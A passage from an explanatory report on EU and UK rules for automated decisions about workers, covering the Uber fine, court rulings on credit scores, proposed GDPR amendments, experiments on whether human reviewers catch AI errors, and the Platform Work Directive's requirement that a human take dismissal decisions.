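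The other part concerns facts. The regulator says that software alone permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, and Uber says that it has never automated a permanent closure. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* notes that an appeal would test this disagreement. As paraphrased in newspapers, Uber's public position isn't entirely consistent. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber saying that it "no longer" closed accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which would imply that it once did. Uber can settle the point if it kept records of who reviewed the low-rated drivers; otherwise it will face the same difficulty as in 2023.

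Large fines often shrink on appeal, as Amazon's French one did. Even if this one is upheld, the money won't go to the drivers, who must claim their lost earnings separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing such a claim. A driver whom the software cut off in 2018 has waited eight years for a finding that Uber acted unlawfully, and has yet to receive compensation.

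### When a score becomes the decision

An organisation can also buy a score from another company and have its own employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the result to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

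If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given her a full explanation, because the lender that made the decision didn't know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it had decided nothing. The Court of Justice prevented this by ruling that producing the score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person affected invokes it.

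Formally, SCHUFA gave advice, because lenders could ignore the score without penalty and without explaining themselves to SCHUFA. But the court looked at what lenders usually did with the score. So a recommendation can count as a decision if the people who receive it usually follow it, even if nobody has ordered them to.

Suppose the depot buys its packers' scores from a software company, and the shift manager nearly always dismisses anyone below 60. By the court's reasoning, the software company may itself be making automated decisions about the packers. The ruling adds less if the depot calculates the scores itself, because the depot is then responsible for both the score and the dismissal, and the issue is whether the manager's review was a token one.

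The court did not say what rate of agreement with a score counts as drawing "strongly" on it, and agreement alone is an imperfect measure. If 100 packers score below 60 and the manager dismisses 95 of them, she may have followed the score blindly, or she may have read every file and found that 95 packers really were doing badly. Her decisions are more revealing where the score has missed something. She seems to be judging for herself if the five she spared include everyone who had been training a colleague or had just returned from hospital. But if she dismissed those people and spared five friends, her review is worthless, even though she overrode the score just as often.

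One objection to the ruling is that it makes a supplier's legal duties depend on what its customers do. The same score could be advice at one depot and a decision at another, and the supplier may not know which. That is a real burden, but suppliers can ask customers how they use the scores, write limits into contracts and stop selling to those who ignore them. Making the customer solely responsible would exempt the only company that knows how the score works.

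A second ruling, in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company claims these are trade secrets, it must put that claim before a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose, rather than simply refuse. Three months later, according to Rijo, an Austrian court relied on the judgment to give a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. A dismissed worker may be able to use the same rule, but she first has to find out that software made the decision.

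### How far the EU's amendments have got

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. The revised article would state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission maintained that the package would not weaken existing protections.

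The written conditions would be much the same, but the wording could matter in a doubtful case. If the law starts with a prohibition, a company has to show that it fits an exception. If it starts with permission, the company can more easily argue that it may go ahead unless somebody shows otherwise. That wording also weakens the regulators' view that workers needn't object first.

Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, did not want to go that far. Their first draft had apparently dropped the new structure by March 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the "prohibition with limited exemptions".

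But the compromise keeps another of the Commission's changes, which affects the contract exception. The preamble to the June draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), addresses when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. It says that a company may use solely automated processing even if a human could have made the same decision.

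The new passage would remove the best argument against the depot. At present, a packer can argue that the automatic email isn't necessary because her manager could have decided, but that would no longer be enough. The depot would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, and courts would have to work out what "necessary" means without the comparison with a human. If the depot succeeded, the packer would lose her right to a human decision beforehand and keep only the right to ask for one later. Courts could still resist, because a preamble guides the interpretation of the article but doesn't override it. Still, this change might harm workers more than the one the governments rejected.

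Changes to the right of access could also matter, because the Uber cases depended on drivers getting their data. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A driver who wants her records to fight a dismissal might fall under that description. The June draft focuses instead on abusive intent, which the company would have to demonstrate, and gives examples such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. This test is narrower and probably safer for workers. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that the European Trade Union Institute has concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

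None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 applies until the EU institutions reach a deal. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and its final wording may differ from the June draft. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. The Parliament's work on the package stopped for a time because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation. National leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely.

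### Britain's change of default

Britain kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but has since loosened it more than the Commission proposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

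The new rules no longer require a person to review a decision beforehand, but their safeguards resemble those that the EU attaches to its exceptions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from the rules.

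A depot in Leeds no longer breaks data protection law merely by sending the automatic email without anyone reading the packer's file. She can demand that a person reconsider the decision, and she may also have a claim for unfair dismissal. But if she doesn't know about her right to a review or is too discouraged to use it, no person has to consider her case.

British Uber drivers may be slightly better protected than British packers. The GDPR applies to companies established in the EU even when the people whose data they handle live elsewhere, which is why drivers from London could sue Uber's Dutch company in Amsterdam. They may still be able to rely on the EU version of Article 22 if the Dutch company remains responsible for decisions about them. A driver for a purely British firm would have to use the new British rules.

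## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct machines

Article 22, like most rules of its kind, lets software recommend a decision as long as a person makes it. That protects a packer or a driver only if the person notices when the recommendation is wrong. Company records can't fully show whether reviewers notice, because nobody knows for certain which drivers referred to Uber's risk team had really cheated. In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many reviewers catch.

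*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) compared 41 laws, bills and other policy documents with the evidence available before most of the recent experiments. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some called for officials to use their own discretion, and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concluded that people couldn't reliably do what any of these policies asked. They tended to follow bad advice, and they were usually wrong when they overruled software. American judges, for instance, often rejected a program's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which put more people in jail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, is less pessimistic. It describes an experiment in which judges followed a program's recommendations 70% of the time, and a 2025 study in which some judges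 outperformed the software.

Green also points out that an agency typically buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

### Recruiters with a biased assistant

Of the decisions studied in the recent experiments, hiring is the closest to dismissal, and human review is already the norm in hiring. *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

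In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how well such review works against racial bias. They recruited 528 people online to complete four rounds of résumé screening each. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally good. The fifth was unqualified. Participants saw no recommendations in the first round. In the other rounds, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

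The table gives the results for the eight better-paid jobs in the study.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | How often people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
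| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For the eight low-paid jobs, people went along with severe bias in the recommendations about 85% of the time. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor still shifted by about 45 percentage points in one of the severe conditions.

Participants may have had sensible reasons to follow the software, even though these numbers look like blind obedience. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Each participant also saw severe bias in only one round, and a single list with two white names on it doesn't show whether the software is biased or those two men were the best. Even a very careful reviewer would struggle to detect bias while approving cases one at a time. Detecting it is a separate job that requires comparing the outcomes of hundreds of cases.

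In 15% of the rounds, careless participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the software never recommended. The researchers excluded those rounds from the analysis.

Professionals followed software far less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. These professionals judged real applicants who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

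About a third of the professionals had no software. Another third had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. In the researchers' tests, the generic program classified just over 91% of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5%. The researchers told participants which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

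Even when the program graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the software. But they followed the generic program as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Participants without software tended to favour women. Those with the fair program treated men and women about equally, while those with the generic program favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

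The Commission's summaries stress different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) said that oversight alone was insufficient to prevent discrimination. Both can be true. A program that changes five choices in every hundred has little influence on any one manager, but if those changes always go against women, a large employer will turn away a lot of them.

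It isn't obvious why the two experiments had such different results. The professionals saw six facts about each applicant in a small table, which is easier to judge unaided than five résumés in four minutes. They had also stated what they were looking for before they saw any recommendations, and that may have made them less suggestible.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the software. If the depot's directors have made clear that they want the threshold of 60 enforced, the shift manager will probably enforce it, whatever she thinks of the score.

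### Which errors people miss

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results, four were wrong. Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had apparently misread a digit, and about 77% of those in which it had taken the number from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors in which the number was in the right place but didn't meet the definition of what they were looking for, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

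The depot's scores could go wrong in either way. If the system records 58 when the packer scored 85, anyone who compares the score with her packing records will see the mistake. But the records will confirm a score of 58 if she ended up with it because she spent the week training a colleague. If ten packers had low scores for reasons like that, a manager with a detection rate of 31% would spare about three of them and dismiss about seven. A manager who works alongside her packers would probably do better than strangers recruited online, but a reviewer at head office might not.

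Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly differed from that of the others (68%, compared with 66%). Wrongly dismissing a good packer is more serious than keeping a slow one, because she loses her job, whereas the depot would lose only a little output. A depot that requires written reasons only from managers who depart from the score is therefore likely to dismiss more packers wrongly.

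Expertise only partly protects reviewers from a machine's errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists assessed 40 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and in 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

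The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues that casts some doubt on the idea that people are especially prone to following machines. People wrote all the advice, and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. Adding a second human reviewer may therefore achieve little if she sees the first one's conclusion before forming her own.

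Training didn't solve the problem in a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4o, about six fictitious patients, which roughly 70% did. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The participants in these experiments all had the case in front of them, but doctors at the US health insurer Cigna reportedly signed denials without opening the patient's file. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. It flags a bill when the patient's diagnosis is not on the list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. A company doctor then signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said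 it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 of them, which would have taken her roughly 40 hours at the average speed. For requests to approve treatment in advance, Cigna's dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes, according to a later ProPublica investigation. At that pace, the 300,000 claims would have kept about 60 doctors busy full-time for the two months.

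Cigna called the first report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". It said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically paid the vast majority of the claims it reviewed, and that the denials made up less than 1% of Cigna's claims. The review happens after treatment, so Cigna says it doesn't deny anyone care. Cigna also says most patients pay nothing extra.

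This is a fair answer to the suggestion that Cigna was withholding treatment. But it includes no other figure for the time doctors spent and no claim that they opened the files. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor from Maryland, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna had called medically unnecessary, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records didn't show a previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

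Cigna had a financial reason not to review each claim properly. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of these tests. Cigna could have paid the claims, or told patients that software had rejected their claims and offered a quick appeal. Instead, patients got a letter signed by a doctor, which gave them good reason to think a doctor had considered their case. Cigna expected only 5% of them to appeal.

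### When reviewers do better

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, improved on their software. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, the software listed 100 candidates. The recruiter could work through the list before searching the database, or skip the list and only search. Either way, she could not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

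Kaya and Bogers measured how likely the women in the database were to be selected compared with the men, where 1 means equally likely.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its top picks) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |
| – those they took from the list | 0.79 |
| – those they found themselves | 0.88 |

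Unlike the résumé screeners, the recruiters could find candidates the software hadn't suggested. They also contacted about 23 people per vacancy, so they could add someone without dropping anyone. The more closely they looked at candidates, the more balanced their selection became. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the study measured only gender balance, not whether the candidates suited the job.

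A laboratory experiment in *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) also found that people who looked up more about the applicants on an AI-ranked list made better selections. Reminding them that they were responsible for the decision, or explaining the AI's possible flaws, didn't strengthen this effect.

Another promising approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the recommendation. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of software. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold only 67 times. In 29 of those cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in 38, about 7% of all assessments, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The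 7% can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, which look far worse, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The study also had no group that saw the AI's estimate first. Still, the experts mostly stuck to their own judgement, and the depot could easily copy the procedure by showing its manager the packer's file before the score.

The evidence that more time helps reviewers is weaker than one might expect. Time pressure didn't make the medical experts switch to a wrong answer more often, though their errors were larger when they did. Beck and colleagues found that slower participants missed fewer errors after adjusting for age, attitudes and other differences, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. Extra time probably helps only if the reviewer has useful information to examine.

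There is even less evidence on accountability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says over-reliance on software appears to vary with accountability, as well as the task and the interface. But the reminders about responsibility had little effect, as did a £0.75 bonus that Beck and colleagues offered to the most accurate 10% of their participants. We can't infer much from so small a bonus about what a manager would do if her job depended on the quality of her reviews.

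The choice of reviewer matters too. Beck and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public, but were no more willing to accept correct advice. An employer is unlikely to choose sceptics on its own initiative, since they would slow the process down.

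More accurate software could make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because a good one let them stop paying attention. If the depot's score is right 99 times out of 100, the manager will have approved many correct dismissals before she reaches the mistaken one, of the packer who was training a colleague.

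*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies that include limiting reviewers' workload and requiring written reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software. It also recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed. An employer could go further and use the experimenters' method, adding a few invented files with known errors to each reviewer's queue. The share of these errors a reviewer catches would show more about how well she checks the software than how often she overrides it.

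### Why the reviewer gets the blame

Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The system was wrong 96% of the time, by the chief's account. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

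The person who approves an output is easy to blame because the file names her but not the people who chose the software, the threshold and the workload months earlier. Uber's defence in the Amsterdam cases likewise relied on employees in Kraków whose expertise the company never explained. EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, disputes several common assumptions about oversight, including the belief that human operators have the authority to decide.

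The shift manager at the depot has good reasons to go along with the score. Her boss will ask why she ignored the system if she keeps a packer who stays slow, but usually nobody will find out if she dismisses one who deserved to stay. Following the score is safer for her until a dismissed packer sues. Then the depot can produce forty approvals she signed, though she had 15 seconds for each and no way of learning about the training week.

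A manager who had the full file, an hour to read it and the power to refuse is still responsible for the dismissal she signs. The depot controls whether she has those things, so it should have to prove that she had them before it can treat the dismissal as her decision.

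## The EU Platform Work Directive: dismissal by a human being only

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a platform worker's contract or account "shall be taken by a human being". The same applies to any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule protects far fewer people than Article 22 of the GDPR, but it is stricter because it has none of Article 22's exceptions.

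Like all directives, this one is addressed to governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law.

### Whom the Directive covers

The Directive defines a digital labour platform as a provider of a service delivered at least partly online, at a customer's request. The platform must organise paid work by individuals as an essential part of that service, and use automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them. Under the preamble, organising work means at least playing a significant role in matching customers with workers. Uber and the food delivery apps fit this definition. The parcel depot almost certainly doesn't, because its packers have regular jobs there and nobody orders an hour of packing through an app. The EU's strictest rule on dismissal by software therefore doesn't protect the packer, though it would protect a courier who delivers the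 depot's parcels through an app.

Most of the rules on software cover both employees and self-employed workers, including drivers like the six whom the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found to be self-employed. But some apply only to employees, including one that forbids platforms to use automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers or endangers their health. That rule is the closest the Directive comes to limiting the pace of work.

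The Directive requires governments to give couriers who work for a subcontractor the same protection as those who work directly for the platform, but the platform and the subcontractor may each blame the other for a decision. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports such a ban on subcontracting.

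### Forbidden data and compulsory information

Article 7 of the Directive bans some uses of workers' data in automated systems outright. The software may not process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about her when she is neither working nor offering to work. It may not predict whether she will join a union or go on strike, or infer characteristics such as her ethnicity, migration status, health or religion. Platforms may not identify someone by searching a database of faces, but they may check a driver's selfie against her own stored photograph.

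These bans are stricter than the rule on dismissal, because a platform can't avoid them by having a person approve the result. According to the preamble, it can't rely on the worker's consent either.

For everything else, the platform has to explain its system. By a courier's first working day, it must tell her which kinds of decisions the software makes or supports, which data and main criteria it uses, how much weight the criteria carry and how her behaviour affects the result. It must also give its grounds for closing accounts or refusing payment. This could settle a question that worried the British Uber drivers in the Oxford study, who didn't know whether turning down a job would reduce their later offers. If refusals count, the platform has to say so, and a driver can then decide whether a bad fare is worth refusing.

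Workers' representatives get a fuller account of a system before the platform introduces it. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable fees. This help is useful because few couriers could interpret a list of weighted criteria on their own.

### What "taken by a human being" adds

Article 10(5), the Directive's rule on human decisions, has no exception for contracts, so the change EU governments want to make to Article 22 of the GDPR wouldn't weaken the rule.

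The rule also covers suspensions, with no minimum length. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found a temporary block on a driver's account too minor for Article 22 to apply. Under the Directive, a person must decide even on a block that lasts one evening. The Directive makes no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, an employee must be available to suspend the driver. A company the size of Uber can easily keep someone on duty all night, but a small platform might find it hard.

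The Directive is less clear about how much the person has to do. In several places it distinguishes decisions taken by a system from decisions supported by one, so software may recommend a suspension but not impose it. If an employee approves forty recommended suspensions without reviewing them, the platform will say that a person took the decisions, and the couriers will say that the software did. The couriers have the better argument, because the rule has little point if a click is enough. But the Directive doesn't use the word "meaningful" here, and it doesn't require the employee to read the file or hear from the courier.

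The Directive does set standards for the people who oversee a platform's automated systems. Platforms must have enough of them, and they need the competence, training and authority to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This protection responds to the problem of Amazon's junior managers, who had to enforce the work rates or answer to their own bosses. However, it applies to people "charged … with the function of oversight and evaluation", and it is unclear from the text whether that includes the employee who decides on a suspension. If it doesn't, a platform could employ a few well-trained overseers and leave the suspensions to a hurried contractor. National laws could fix this by applying the same standards to whoever decides on suspensions.

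A courier also has to find out how the decision was made. Courts can order a platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information, but the Directive doesn't expressly require the platform to record who made each decision, what they looked at or how long they took. The Uber cases showed that the result can depend on such records. The penalties are high enough to make large platforms keep these records, because the GDPR's upper limit on fines also applies to breaches of these rules.

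Some evidence supports requiring human decisions. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and a person might have made some of the same mistakes. Still, some of the workers would probably have kept their accounts if somebody had asked them first.

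### Reasons and review

A courier can ask for an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports, including the fee for a single delivery. The platform must give her a contact person competent to discuss it. For a serious decision, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing.

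The article is headed "Human review", but the paragraph on reviews doesn't specify who must carry them out. It also doesn't bar the person who made the decision from reviewing it, so the employee who rubber-stamped a courier's suspension might then review it.

The deadlines don't fit together well. A platform that has infringed a worker's rights must correct its decision within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from her request for a review to reply to her. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she requests a review on 10 March, it must correct any infringement by 15 March but has until 24 March to reply. If it can't correct the decision, it must compensate her.

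Some self-employed workers don't get these rights. The article excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary. That regulation instead covers their rights to be given reasons and to complain. A freelance cleaner who finds households through an app might be a business user. Uber's drivers may not be, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides transport and is more than an intermediary. The exclusion doesn't affect Article 10(5), so a person must still make any decision to close the cleaner's account.

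### What software may still decide

The Directive still lets software manage most of a courier's working day. The table shows how its rules would apply to a courier who isn't a business user. Article 22 of the GDPR may impose further limits.

| What the app does | Can it do so without a human decision? | What the courier can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a delivery to someone else | Yes | The main criteria, and an explanation |
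| Sets the fee for a delivery | Yes | The main criteria, and an explanation |
| Calculates her rating | Yes | An explanation, and a copy to take to another platform |
| Refuses to pay for one delivery | Probably | Written reasons and a review |
| Suspends her account for an evening | No | A human decision, written reasons and a review |
| Keeps her account open but sends her hardly any work | Unclear | At least an explanation |
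| Predicts from her messages that she will strike | Never, even if a person approves | A stop to the practice |

The Directive requires written reasons for a refusal of payment but, oddly, doesn't list it among the decisions that a person must take. Losing the fee for one delivery is hardly equivalent to losing an account, but losing a month's fees might be, and a court could then require a human decision.

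People who object to any automated direction of workers will find this ban weak. The app can still direct a courier, set her pay and evaluate her work afterwards, but it may not shut her out by itself. This limit is defensible because an error about one delivery costs a few euros and the next offer may be minutes away, while an error about her account can take away her livelihood.

### An open account with no work

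A platform can get rid of a courier without closing her account by lowering her ranking until she receives hardly any offers and gives up. People often call this shadow banning. The drafters seem to have expected it, because the preamble defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. The phrase "equivalent detriment" also suggests judging a decision by its effect rather than its label. Losing 80% of her offers for 30 days costs a courier about as much as a 24-day suspension.

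Software that allocates work limits somebody's access to it every few seconds, because a delivery offered to one courier isn't available to the others. If every fall in ranking counted as a restriction, people would have to approve a vast number of tiny decisions. The Directive can't mean that, because its rules on information and explanation are written for platforms that allocate work automatically. But platforms could easily evade Article 10(5) if no fall in ranking counted.

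Such a penalty is also hard for the courier to detect. Suppose she averages 20 offers a day. If they arrive at random, she will get 16 or fewer on about one day in five, even if her ranking never changes. Over 20 working days, luck matters much less, so 320 offers instead of the expected 400 would strongly suggest that something had changed. But the cause might not be her ranking, because the platform may have recruited more couriers or customers may have ordered less. To identify the cause, she would need to know how many offers similar couriers received in the same area at the same hours, and only the platform has all those figures.

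The Directive gives some help to a courier who has stopped getting offers. Platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting one another, so couriers can compare their numbers. The preamble also envisages explanations for "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions", which fits her case, but she will only ask for one if she already suspects the platform.

Courts can rule on the rule behind a ranking once people know what it is. Simet and Bacciarelli recount that in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Such a system can punish strikers without using any of the data that Article 7 now forbids, because it counts missed shifts regardless of the reason.

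A national law could make Article 10(5) easier to apply by setting a threshold. For example, the platform could compare each courier's offers with those of similar couriers. If her ratings or refusals had cut her offers by more than half for a week, an employee would have to decide whether to let that continue. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a platform might keep its cuts just below it. But an inspector could check whether a cut had crossed the threshold without first proving what the platform intended.

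### Four countries on time

On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the necessary laws. Eight other countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. After the deadline, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, put the number that had passed laws at four. Haász (2026), who draws on the same EUobserver reporting, names Lithuania as the fourth.

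Both counts are probably right. Lithuania's parliament adopted its law on 1 December (ELTA's *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*), the same day the count of three appeared. The changes take effect in January (15min's *Nuo sausio*). Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have put parts of the Directive into law, and that Malta and Cyprus already had rules giving platform workers employment status.

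The Estonian bill shows how a national text can differ from the Directive. ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped* reports that the draft required a human, rather than an algorithm, to make "significant decisions related to account use". The Directive lists restriction, suspension and termination without requiring that they be significant. Under the Estonian wording, a platform could argue that a two-hour block is insignificant. "Account use" might also be narrower than the Directive's "equivalent detriment" if a courier's account stays open but her offers stop, or it could be broader, since using an account includes receiving work through it. This is a news report's paraphrase of a draft, so the law that Estonia adopted may be closer to the Directive. Estonian courts must in any case interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

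Estonia's law also makes platforms explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). The economy ministry didn't expect the business models of Bolt and Wolt to change much, ERR News' *Bolt* reports. That forecast was mainly about employment contracts, which workers would have to seek case by case. Slovakia's law requires platforms to report their activity to the national labour inspectorate and supply data such as the number of workers, their incomes and their hours, according to Teraz.sk's *Digitálne platformy čakajú prísne pravidlá, prezident podpísal zákon* (2026).

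In the other 23 countries, workers have less protection than the Directive requires. As a rule, nobody can enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a courier in Berlin can't yet sue her platform simply for breaching Article 10(5). She can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, though it has exceptions. The European Commission urged governments on deadline day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to the Court of Justice, but the fines can be small for a government that wants to delay. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for being late with a directive on whistleblowers.

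Besides delay, there is a risk that some countries will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. Stawiska reports that unions fear this. The Directive says countries can't use it as grounds for reducing the protection platform workers already have, but a union may need years in court to enforce that.

### Extending the rule to ordinary workplaces

A warehouse packer and a courier can lose their income because of the same kind of score, but only the courier has a right to a human decision under the Directive. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* argues that this boundary makes little sense. People need an explanation and a proper review when a system whose workings they can't see has shaped a decision about their livelihood, whether they work in a warehouse or through an app. The article also cites the labour lawyer David Cabrelli, who cautions that labour law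 has several purposes, so a similar weakness doesn't always call for an identical rule. Many employees, for instance, can already challenge an unfair dismissal, which a self-employed courier usually can't. That may justify different appeal procedures, but it is a poor reason to let software dismiss the packer.

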